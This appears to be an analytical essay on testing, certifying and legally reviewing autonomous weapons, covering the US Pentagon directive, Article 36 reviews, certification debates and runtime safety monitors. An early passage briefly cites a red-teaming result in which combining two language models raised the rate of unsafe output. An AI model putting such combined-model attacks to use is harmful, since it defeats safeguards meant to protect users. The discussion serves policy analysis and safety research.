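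The fifth assumption is perhaps the easiest to overlook. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea across several watches and hands each new officer its own earlier guesses mixed in with real observations. The system no longer behaves as it did in testing, but nobody has installed anything, so nothing prompts a new round of tests. For the seventh, they cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two language models together, although each model alone produced it less than 3 per cent of the time.

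Richard and colleagues argue that the fielded agent is no longer like the tested one, which undermines the reasoning of the assurance case. They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave as a whole.

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims can still stand if the methods for testing them mature. Testers could support the claim that an agent is fit for one defined role in stated circumstances. They could judge the agent's whole sequence of steps, so that a good final answer does not hide dangerous steps along the way. They could also show that a separate checker blocks certain serious actions, and run the same task many times from the same starting point to measure how much the results vary and set a baseline for detecting later changes. Some of the evidence can come only from service. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence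 to have an expiry date and an owner.

The study covers command and control, where agents advise and coordinate, and leaves out simple rule-based systems and conventional machine learning. Its findings therefore apply to a weapon only to the extent that it plans, remembers and adapts, as the weapons Roff and Danks had in mind would. The study also infers the weaknesses from descriptions of methods, without running any tests, and notes that classified programmes may have answers the public cannot see. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about judging what militaries can do in private, but it is not a positive reason to trust an adaptive weapon.

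### Where testing works well

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept most of this and reply that it does not apply to every such weapon. Missile defence, for example, is a narrow job that suits testing. Engineers can test a gun like the Phalanx across the full range of speeds and courses its radar might register, focus on the borderline values, and check the computer's outputs with live fire at target drones. The gun's rules do not change through learning. Few harmless objects approach a warship on the open sea at the speed of a missile, so the problem of false alarms among many harmless objects mostly disappears.

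Scharre partly agrees. He thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings, such as undersea, where there may be no civilians to hit. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the weather, road types and speeds for which a car is fit, then test it in a sample of those conditions. Richard and colleagues see this as a model for military systems, but warn that a battlefield is much harder to specify in advance than a road network and that drivers rarely face an enemy.

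The reply is a good one for the weapons it describes, and it explains why decades of experience with missile defence provide so little evidence about a drone that hunts vehicles among villages. It also means that the relevance of the test record depends on whether the crew uses the weapon in the conditions it was tested in. If a ship moves from the open sea into a strait full of airliners and returning friendly helicopters, its gun may be outside those conditions even though the gun has not changed.

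## Certification and official approval

A test record doesn't establish whether the results are good enough, for which uses, or who will answer for the decision to go ahead. Civil aviation settles these questions through certification. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must convince a regulator that the design meets published requirements. Passengers, who never see the test data, rely on a standard set before the tests, a regulator that could have refused approval, and officials who must answer for what they signed.

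Certification makes the existing measurements of a weapon more believable, though it adds no new ones. The manufacturer cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results, and an outsider looks for faults that the manufacturer might have preferred to miss. Allies and the public cannot inspect a weapon's test data, so official approval may be the main evidence they get. Its value to them depends on what the authority checks and whether it ever refuses approval.

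### Which American weapons need senior review

The United States has one of the most detailed public procedures for approving autonomous weapons. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and a legal review for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, which means top defence officials must approve them before development and again before fielding.

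The directive exempts the following from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
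- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A supervised Phalanx gun on a crewed warship is therefore exempt from senior review. A new weapon like the Harpy, which searches for radars and destroys them, would need that review, as would any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets and can kill them.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on how its owner intends to use it. If the armed forces buy a drone like Anduril's Altius only for attacks that an operator approves, it counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review, even though changing a software setting may be enough to make it autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without fresh approval. This safeguard relies on commanders obeying the rule under pressure, because the rule does not require engineers to remove the capability.

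The boundary is also unclear for groups of targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security describes a swarm launched against a formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive's glossary excludes general classes of target, such as every tank of a certain model, but it does not settle whether the drones may hunt down the individual tanks of a scattered formation.

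The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or autonomous systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that sifts intelligence and recommends targets to a commander would probably count as a non-weapon system, although Just Security considers its place in the Pentagon's categories uncertain. Yet the commander might rely on such an agent more than on any missile's guidance system.

### What the officials have to verify

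Three officials must agree at each of two stages, before development and before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
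|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon will keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else stop or consult the operator | A monitoring scheme can spot changes in surroundings, data or use that might cause failures |
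| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The early approval can stop a bad design before the Pentagon has spent most of the money. It does not cover basic research, because formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design. The later approval applies to any weapon that goes into operational use, even a prototype, so a service cannot avoid it by calling a deployed weapon an experiment.

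None of these requirements contains a number. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that defends "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is reasonable in a document that has to cover both missile defence and armed ground robots, but it gives up one of the main benefits of a certificate, which is a pass mark fixed before the results come in. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and an outsider would need to see those thresholds to know what an approval means.

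The directive also defines failure by what commanders and operators intended. Unintended engagements are those they did not mean to happen, including ones that cause excessive harm to bystanders. If a commander mistakenly orders an attack on a wedding convoy and the weapon carries it out perfectly, the engagement is wrongful, but the weapon has not failed under this definition. The review addresses such mistakes only indirectly, through training, doctrine and the law.

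### Waivers and modified weapons

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request the waiver. A waiver removes the need for senior approval, but the directive's separate rules on testing still apply, and the services must still carry out their legal reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The 2026 defence act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each one.

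A waiver can be justified because soldiers under attack from a new kind of drone may be safer with a half-proven defence than with none. However, urgent need tends to arise when an enemy has just changed its methods, which is also when existing test results are least likely to apply.

Modifications are a more common problem. A previously approved weapon needs new senior approval, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Someone has to judge whether a change is that large, and a working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service or agency that owns it asks.

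Smaller changes still call for testing. The Congressional Research Service explains that any change to a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, requires the weapon to be evaluated again. The directive itself is slightly weaker, because the extra testing takes place "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the office that oversees realistic trials of American weapons. Retesting a drone that gets frequent software updates therefore depends partly on that office having enough staff to keep up.

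The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen when a design changes but its safety analysis is not updated. Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times* in 2019 that Boeing's analysis for the American regulator assumed a new flight-control program could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but some of the regulator's engineers continued to rely on the old figure. The regulator certified the aircraft, and 346 people died when two of them crashed after the program repeatedly pushed their noses down. Changes to a retrained target recogniser are harder to track, because no single figure captures them.

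### Legal reviews under Article 36

Most states with large arms industries have a separate legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, "in some or all circumstances", of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The United States never ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policies.

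Lawyers reviewing a weapon first check whether a treaty bans it outright, as treaties ban blinding lasers and, for their parties, anti-personnel mines. They then apply general rules. The weapon must not be of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Reviewers traditionally consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to foresee every way a soldier might misuse it.

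A legal review of a rifle can leave out most of the difficult law, because the rifle can hit what the soldier aims at and the soldier must tell fighters from civilians. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's task, so its lawfulness depends on how well it recognises targets and in which surroundings. To assess this, the lawyer needs error rates for places like those where the armed forces will use the weapon, not just a description of the warhead. Any weakness in the test data therefore weakens her assessment.

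The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon for some uses and not others. She might approve loitering munitions for use against radars on an empty plateau but not in a town. Commanders then know the limits of the approval. But a reviewer cannot judge in advance whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. That depends on who is near the target on the day and how much its destruction matters, so a weapon that has passed its review can still be used in an unlawful attack.

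Under the treaty, each state reviews its own weapons and decides how to organise the work. The treaty sets up no inspectorate, and states need not publish their findings, so an adversary has little reason to be reassured by them. In its 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to also review existing weapons after modifying them. For a weapon that learns or receives frequent updates, following this advice would mean continual legal review, and few legal offices can test software themselves.

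### British and NATO rules

The United Kingdom, a party to the protocol, assigns its Article 36 reviews to military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy allows people to exercise control by setting the system's operating limits in advance, without watching each attack, so control can depend heavily on the judgment of whoever approves those limits.

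More detailed duties followed in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It applies to AI across the ministry, including robotic and autonomous systems. Teams have to assess ethical as well as technical risks throughout a system's life, and the ministry's main organisations must each appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. These duties add to the older British requirement for a safety case (a form of assurance case), which is an argument from evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

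Britain also has an example of a safety case that failed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger through poor work. They had left more than 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave named the people and companies he held responsible, and the government set up an independent Military Aviation Authority after the review.

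The Nimrod's approval process failed, but the written safety case and named signatories allowed an investigator to find out how. An autonomous weapon fielded on a commander's hunch would leave much less to investigate. Even with good records, a fault in a neural network would be much harder to find than one in the Nimrod, a conventional aircraft whose pipes an inspector could look at.

NATO has agreed on general principles but leaves most decisions to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. In 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and public bodies apply these principles. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO called for shared facilities and methods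 for allies to test AI. Neither strategy gives NATO the power to license a member's weapons, so a soldier who fights beside an ally's autonomous weapon still depends mainly on that ally's approval process. Common tests would at least let the soldier's officers compare the results.

### Cummings's case for certification

Diplomats often speak of "meaningful human control" as the condition for accepting autonomous weapons. Mary Cummings, the roboticist and former fighter pilot who wrote *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues that diplomats should aim for "meaningful human certification" instead. She thinks certification should require objective, rigorous tests showing that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances, as well as protection against hacking and against tricks that fool its sensors.

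She argues that human control is weak in combat because people react slowly, tire, and misread poor information under stress. A pilot who must approve an attack within seconds may add no useful judgement. People can do more good earlier, when they have time to decide which targets are legitimate and check whether the weapon can find them reliably. The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, fits her argument. A gunship crew looking for a different building fired on the hospital for about half an hour and killed 42 people, even though humans were in control throughout and the hospital was on a list of protected sites.

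Cummings's certification proposal is stricter than it may sound, because it would probably amount to a ban on some weapons. She has long argued that machines do well at tasks governed by skill and clear rules but badly at tasks that require reasoning from experience under uncertainty. A weapon with a well-defined target might pass her test, while one meant to judge the intentions of people in a crowded street would probably fail.

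Advocates of human control reply that a certificate is based on past tests. An examiner cannot know what a particular street will look like next spring, but a person who sees it at the time may notice something that nobody thought to test. Cummings's argument shows that such a person often fails, but not that the examiner would have succeeded. It is also possible to require both certification and human control. The best reason for choosing between them is that waiting for an operator's approval can remove the speed the armed forces wanted from the weapon.

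Another objection is that certification depends on test results, and testers would need an impractical number of trials to reveal the rare failures that matter most. Cummings's test adds a comparison with people, so someone also has to measure how well people do.

### As good as a soldier

To certify that an autonomous weapon is "at least as good as a soldier", an examiner needs to know how often soldiers attack the wrong person or object. Armed forces collect little of the data needed to calculate that rate. They investigate some reports of civilian deaths, which gives an incomplete count of the errors. They do not count the times a soldier saw a civilian, considered firing and rightly held back, so nobody knows the total number of decisions from which to calculate an error rate.

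The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that robots might one day behave more ethically in war than people, drew on a US Army mental health survey from Iraq in 2006. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. The finding is evidence against idealizing human restraint. But the survey measured how many people had ever done such things, not how often they chose the wrong target, so it does not provide a benchmark for autonomous weapons.

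Whether a weapon should pass can depend on the missing figure, the rate at which soldiers attack wrongly. If the weapon attacks wrongly in 1 encounter out of 1,000 and soldiers do so in 1 out of 500, the weapon errs half as often as they do. If soldiers do so in 1 out of 5,000, it errs five times as often. An examiner who knows only that the human rate lies between those two rates cannot tell whether the weapon should pass.

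Researchers could narrow the range in the laboratory by showing soldiers and machines the same scenes and comparing their mistakes. But soldiers in a simulator aren't afraid of dying, and the result depends on which soldiers the examiner chooses. A rested specialist with a good camera and ten minutes to think will do better than a frightened conscript at night. The fairest comparison may be with a soldier aided by the same sensors and software, since a modern army could use that combination instead.

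Even an accurate average can hide an increased risk to one group of civilians. In a hypothetical 10,000 encounters with civilians, 1,000 are with herders who carry long sticks. Soldiers wrongly attack ten people, one of them a herder, so the risk is 1 in 1,000 for herders and for everyone else. A new weapon wrongly attacks only six people, but all six are herders, because it mistakes their sticks for rifles. An examiner who saw only the totals would approve the weapon because the average risk had fallen by 40 per cent, even though the risk to herders had risen sixfold.

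Unequal errors of this kind are common in machine vision. Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that many face-recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. People also make unequal errors. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues found that players of a video game shot armed black men more quickly than armed white men, and mistakenly shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. An examiner should therefore break down the results of both the weapon and the soldiers by group. Each group then needs enough trials, which multiplies the cost of testing.

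The total number of attacks also matters. If a weapon halves the rate of wrongful attacks but is so cheap and safe for its users that they attack four times as often, the number of wrongful attacks doubles. A certificate for the individual weapon would not reveal this. The law of war also requires precautions in each attack, so a commander cannot defend a careless one by pointing to a good average.

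Defenders of the human standard can answer that some comparison is unavoidable. An army that rejects an autonomous weapon will usually send soldiers or less discriminating weapons instead, and their mistakes will also harm civilians, so demanding perfection could lead to more deaths. This is a good argument for collecting the missing data, and for approving a weapon when it outperforms people by so much that the uncertainty does not matter. It does little to support a general claim that a weapon has matched the average soldier.

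### The record of the American review

The Pentagon introduced senior review of autonomous weapons in 2012, but by 2019 no weapon had gone through it. The services may have been buying only exempt weapons, such as supervised missile defences, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged them from proposing anything else. In either case, the reviewing officials had no experience of judging a finished autonomous weapon.

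Later information goes mainly to Congress. The 2025 defence act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public knows far less. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American armed forces do not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has not said so directly.

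An airline passenger can look up accidents, grounded aircraft and changes that the regulator demanded. The public has no list of the autonomous weapons approved or refused in senior review, so it cannot tell how strict the review is. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors is understandable, but publishing the number of weapons that officials have approved, rejected or sent back would reveal little to an enemy.

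The review also relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is shrinking. The director approves the operational test plans of major programmes, sets standards for data collection and judges whether the testing has been rigorous enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Supporters of such cuts think the office duplicates tests that the services already run and delays weapons that soldiers need. But outside review is most useful when testers have a reason to want a weapon to pass, and the services do because they want the weapons they are testing.

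Officials are also trying to speed up approvals more widely. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November 2026 memo from Hegseth is meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A supervised autonomous gun that protects a base from drone swarms is already exempt from senior review, so the ordinary process is the main check on such weapons before soldiers depend on them.

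### The law in late 2026

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to accelerate their use of AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, a period that ended by late September. No revised directive appears to have become public since then, though one may exist. A law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but does not require it to tell the public. The January 2023 version remains the one outsiders can examine.

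Congress meanwhile considered putting the rules into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to change. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, and on 8 June Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which covers the design and safety of autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly used a third bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and large parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill.

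The draft would codify the existing review process and set criteria for testing. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and adequate monitoring data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft essentially bans lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban is weaker than it sounds, because the directive already requires appropriate judgement and the committee also urged the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible.

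Two other provisions could do more to improve approvals. One would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The other would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. With good records, examiners could begin to count wrongful attacks in use and withdraw an approval when the count is too high. However, a loitering munition destroys itself on impact, so it would have to transmit its records first, and the jamming that led its owners to make it autonomous might block the transmission.

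The House committee's version also included a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

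The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, though the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the two chambers still had differences. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the title on research and testing has sections on the deputy directors of the operational test office and on a repository for test data, but none that codifies senior review or creates the incident repository. If the negotiators kept those provisions, they put them in a later part of the bill. As of 8 December the bill was still a proposal, so the Senate's new duties did not yet bind the Pentagon.

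### A developer's verdict on its own model

Official approval is based on the assumption that the state decides whether a weapon is fit for use. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of what should happen when the developer of a component thinks the weapon is unfit. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that the leading AI models at the time were not reliable enough to power them.

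The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When the two sides failed to agree, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The developer's views deserve some weight because it has seen the model fail in ways that a customer may not discover for months, and it knows something about how the training produced those failures. Its warnings are also more credible than its praise when they lose it a contract. In 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, advised against launching in unusually cold weather because they doubted that the rubber seals would hold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day,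 killing its crew of seven.

On the other hand, a company that refuses to allow a use of its model doesn't answer to voters for the country's defence. It may be refusing for political or commercial reasons, and it may not know about the classified tests or the other safeguards around its model. For example, Claude might be unfit to choose targets alone but acceptable as one part of a weapon that can only attack radars at sea. If each supplier could veto particular uses, a commander might also lose access to a vital component in the middle of a war.

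The courts have so far ruled once for each side. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

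These rulings concern speech and the security of supply, not whether Claude can select targets reliably, so a company could lose its case and still be right about its model. Officials can treat the developer's judgement as evidence without giving the developer a veto. The American review does not currently guarantee that this judgement will be considered, because the working group that supports the senior officials consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel. The officials could require the developer to state the known limits of its model in writing, and then record why they accept or reject each warning. The developer would need to update the statement for every new version, since Amodei's verdict applied to the models of early 2026 and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

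## Hard limits and monitors that override the weapon

Even if nobody can show that a weapon will always choose its targets well, engineers and commanders can limit the harm from its bad choices. They can restrict where, when and what it attacks, and add a simple device that overrides it when it is about to break a restriction. Reviewers can then focus on the restrictions and the device, which are far easier to check than a neural network.

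### Limits on area, time, targets and number of attacks

Limits on area and time give a weapon fewer chances to go wrong, even though they don't make it better at recognising targets. Suppose a drone passes 50 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000. In a two-hour search it passes 100 vehicles, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is nearly 10 per cent. In a 12-minute search it passes ten, and the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

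A cap on the number of attacks matters most when errors are systematic. If a software fault makes a drone classify every vehicle as a tank, shortening its search hardly helps, because it will attack the first lorry it meets. But a drone that carries one warhead can make only one wrongful attack. The cap applies to each drone, so an army that launches 500 of them could still make 500 wrongful attacks.

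Restrictions on target type are weaker than they look because they usually depend on the image classifier. A rule to attack only tanks then fails whenever the classifier labels a lorry as a tank. A clock, a counter and a navigation system can enforce the other limits without the classifier. Designers can make a restriction on target type firmer by building it into the sensor. A seeker that responds only to radar signals cannot home in on a lorry, though it may still home in on a civilian weather radar.

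### Proving that a limit holds

Testing samples a weapon's behaviour, while formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds in every case the model covers. Verification is attractive when testing alone would take too long. In civil aviation, for example, the worst failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer would need some three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that by testing alone.

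Suppose a drone that can hover must not cross a boundary. If *d* is its distance from the line, *v* its speed towards the line and *a* the deceleration it can always achieve, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it is safe only while *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. A drone that has not crossed the line is therefore still unsafe if it is moving too fast to stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

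To prove that braking works, define a safety margin *h* = 2*ad* − *v*². While the drone brakes, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* shrinks at the rate *a*. The margin therefore changes at the rate

−2*av* + 2*va* = 0

The margin stays constant, so a drone that starts to brake before *h* turns negative will stop before the line, whatever its speed and distance. A drone that is travelling at 20 metres per second and can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared has to start braking 40 metres from the line. If the computer takes half a second to respond, the drone needs another 10 metres.

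This proof covers infinitely many approaches without a single flight, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the drone. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the drone needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. Engineers can repeat the proof with the lowest deceleration they consider credible, but this widens the buffer and leaves the drone a smaller area to work in.

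Proving something similar about the target recogniser is much harder. Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of learned controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. Researchers have proved that small changes to a particular image will not alter a network's answer, but this does not show that the answer was right. A proof needs a property stated mathematically, and no one can yet state "attacks only lawful targets" that way.

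### One cycle of a runtime monitor

In runtime assurance, engineers leave the complex controller in charge of the mission but add a monitor and a backup controller, both simple enough to verify. They then don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. This design, called the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to machines controlled by current AI.

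Suppose a commander approves a drone to attack armoured vehicles inside a certain area until three o'clock, and no more than twice. Many times a second, the monitor goes through the following cycle:

1. It reads the drone's position and speed, the time and the number of attacks so far, and checks that the readings are plausible.
2. It receives the next command from the complex controller, such as a turn to the north or an attack on a vehicle.
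3. It calculates where the command would take the drone, and whether the backup controller could still keep the drone within its operating envelope from there.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it blocks the command and gives control to the backup, which holds fire and flies back towards the middle of the area.

Designers also have to choose when to return control to the complex controller. They could do so as soon as the drone is back within its limits, or only after some further condition is met, such as a human check.

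The backup can be simple because it does not have to perform the mission well. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. This is a considerable advantage for an army that must update its drones every few days. The advantage is limited to the properties that the monitor checks, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

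### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters applies the same idea to a human controller. It takes over briefly when a pilot has passed out, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

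According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover. When that path is about to enter a buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

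Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

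Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, this record would rule out a failure rate above about 0.2 per cent. If recoveries on the same flight tended to succeed or fail together, the record is closer to 103 independent trials, which would rule out only rates above about 3 per cent.

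The system entered service in late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts may come from different years. According to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), the system is still being expanded and upgraded. The saves are strong evidence that it works when it activates. Estimating how often it fails to activate would also require counting the crashes of aircraft that had it switched on.

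The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe this figure as a design aim based on past accidents. They interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in tests, a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training, and two arrows on the display that moved towards each other as a recovery approached. In an earlier study cited by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

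*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports that in the first year of interviews, ordinary F-16 pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. But Lyons and colleagues see a danger that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go.

Auto GCAS's task is unusually easy for a monitor because the ground stays where the map shows it, no adversary is disguising it, and climbing is nearly always safe. A monitor on an autonomous weapon would seldom have these advantages.

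### Limits that nobody can write down

A computer can check whether a position satisfies the rule "stay inside this box" because the box is a list of coordinates. The rule "do not attack anyone who is surrendering" cannot be reduced to a check like that. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, provided that he does not fight or try to escape. A soldier might express an intention to surrender by raising his hands, waving a shirt or walking out behind comrades who have already given up, but raised hands might also mean only that he is climbing out of a trench.

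Engineers could substitute a rule they can state, such as never attacking a person whose hands are above their shoulders. This would not protect a wounded man lying on the ground, and enemy soldiers could exploit the rule by advancing with their hands up. The monitor would also need an image classifier to locate the hands, which is the kind of component it was meant to constrain.

A ban on attacking people directly would avoid many of these cases. But tanks have crews who can surrender, and a lorry that looks military may have a civilian driver. The ban replaces the problem of judging people's intentions with the problem of identifying who is inside a vehicle.

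### Errors that the monitor shares

Even where engineers can state a rule precisely, the monitor has to learn from sensors whether the weapon is about to break it. In an illustrative case, a weapon proposes 10,000 attacks, of which 1 per cent, or 100, would be wrongful. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors, 10 wrongful attacks remain, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If it uses the same sensors as the weapon and therefore misses half the errors, 50 remain, a rate of 0.5 per cent. In general, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c* leave a rate of

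*e*(1 − *c*)

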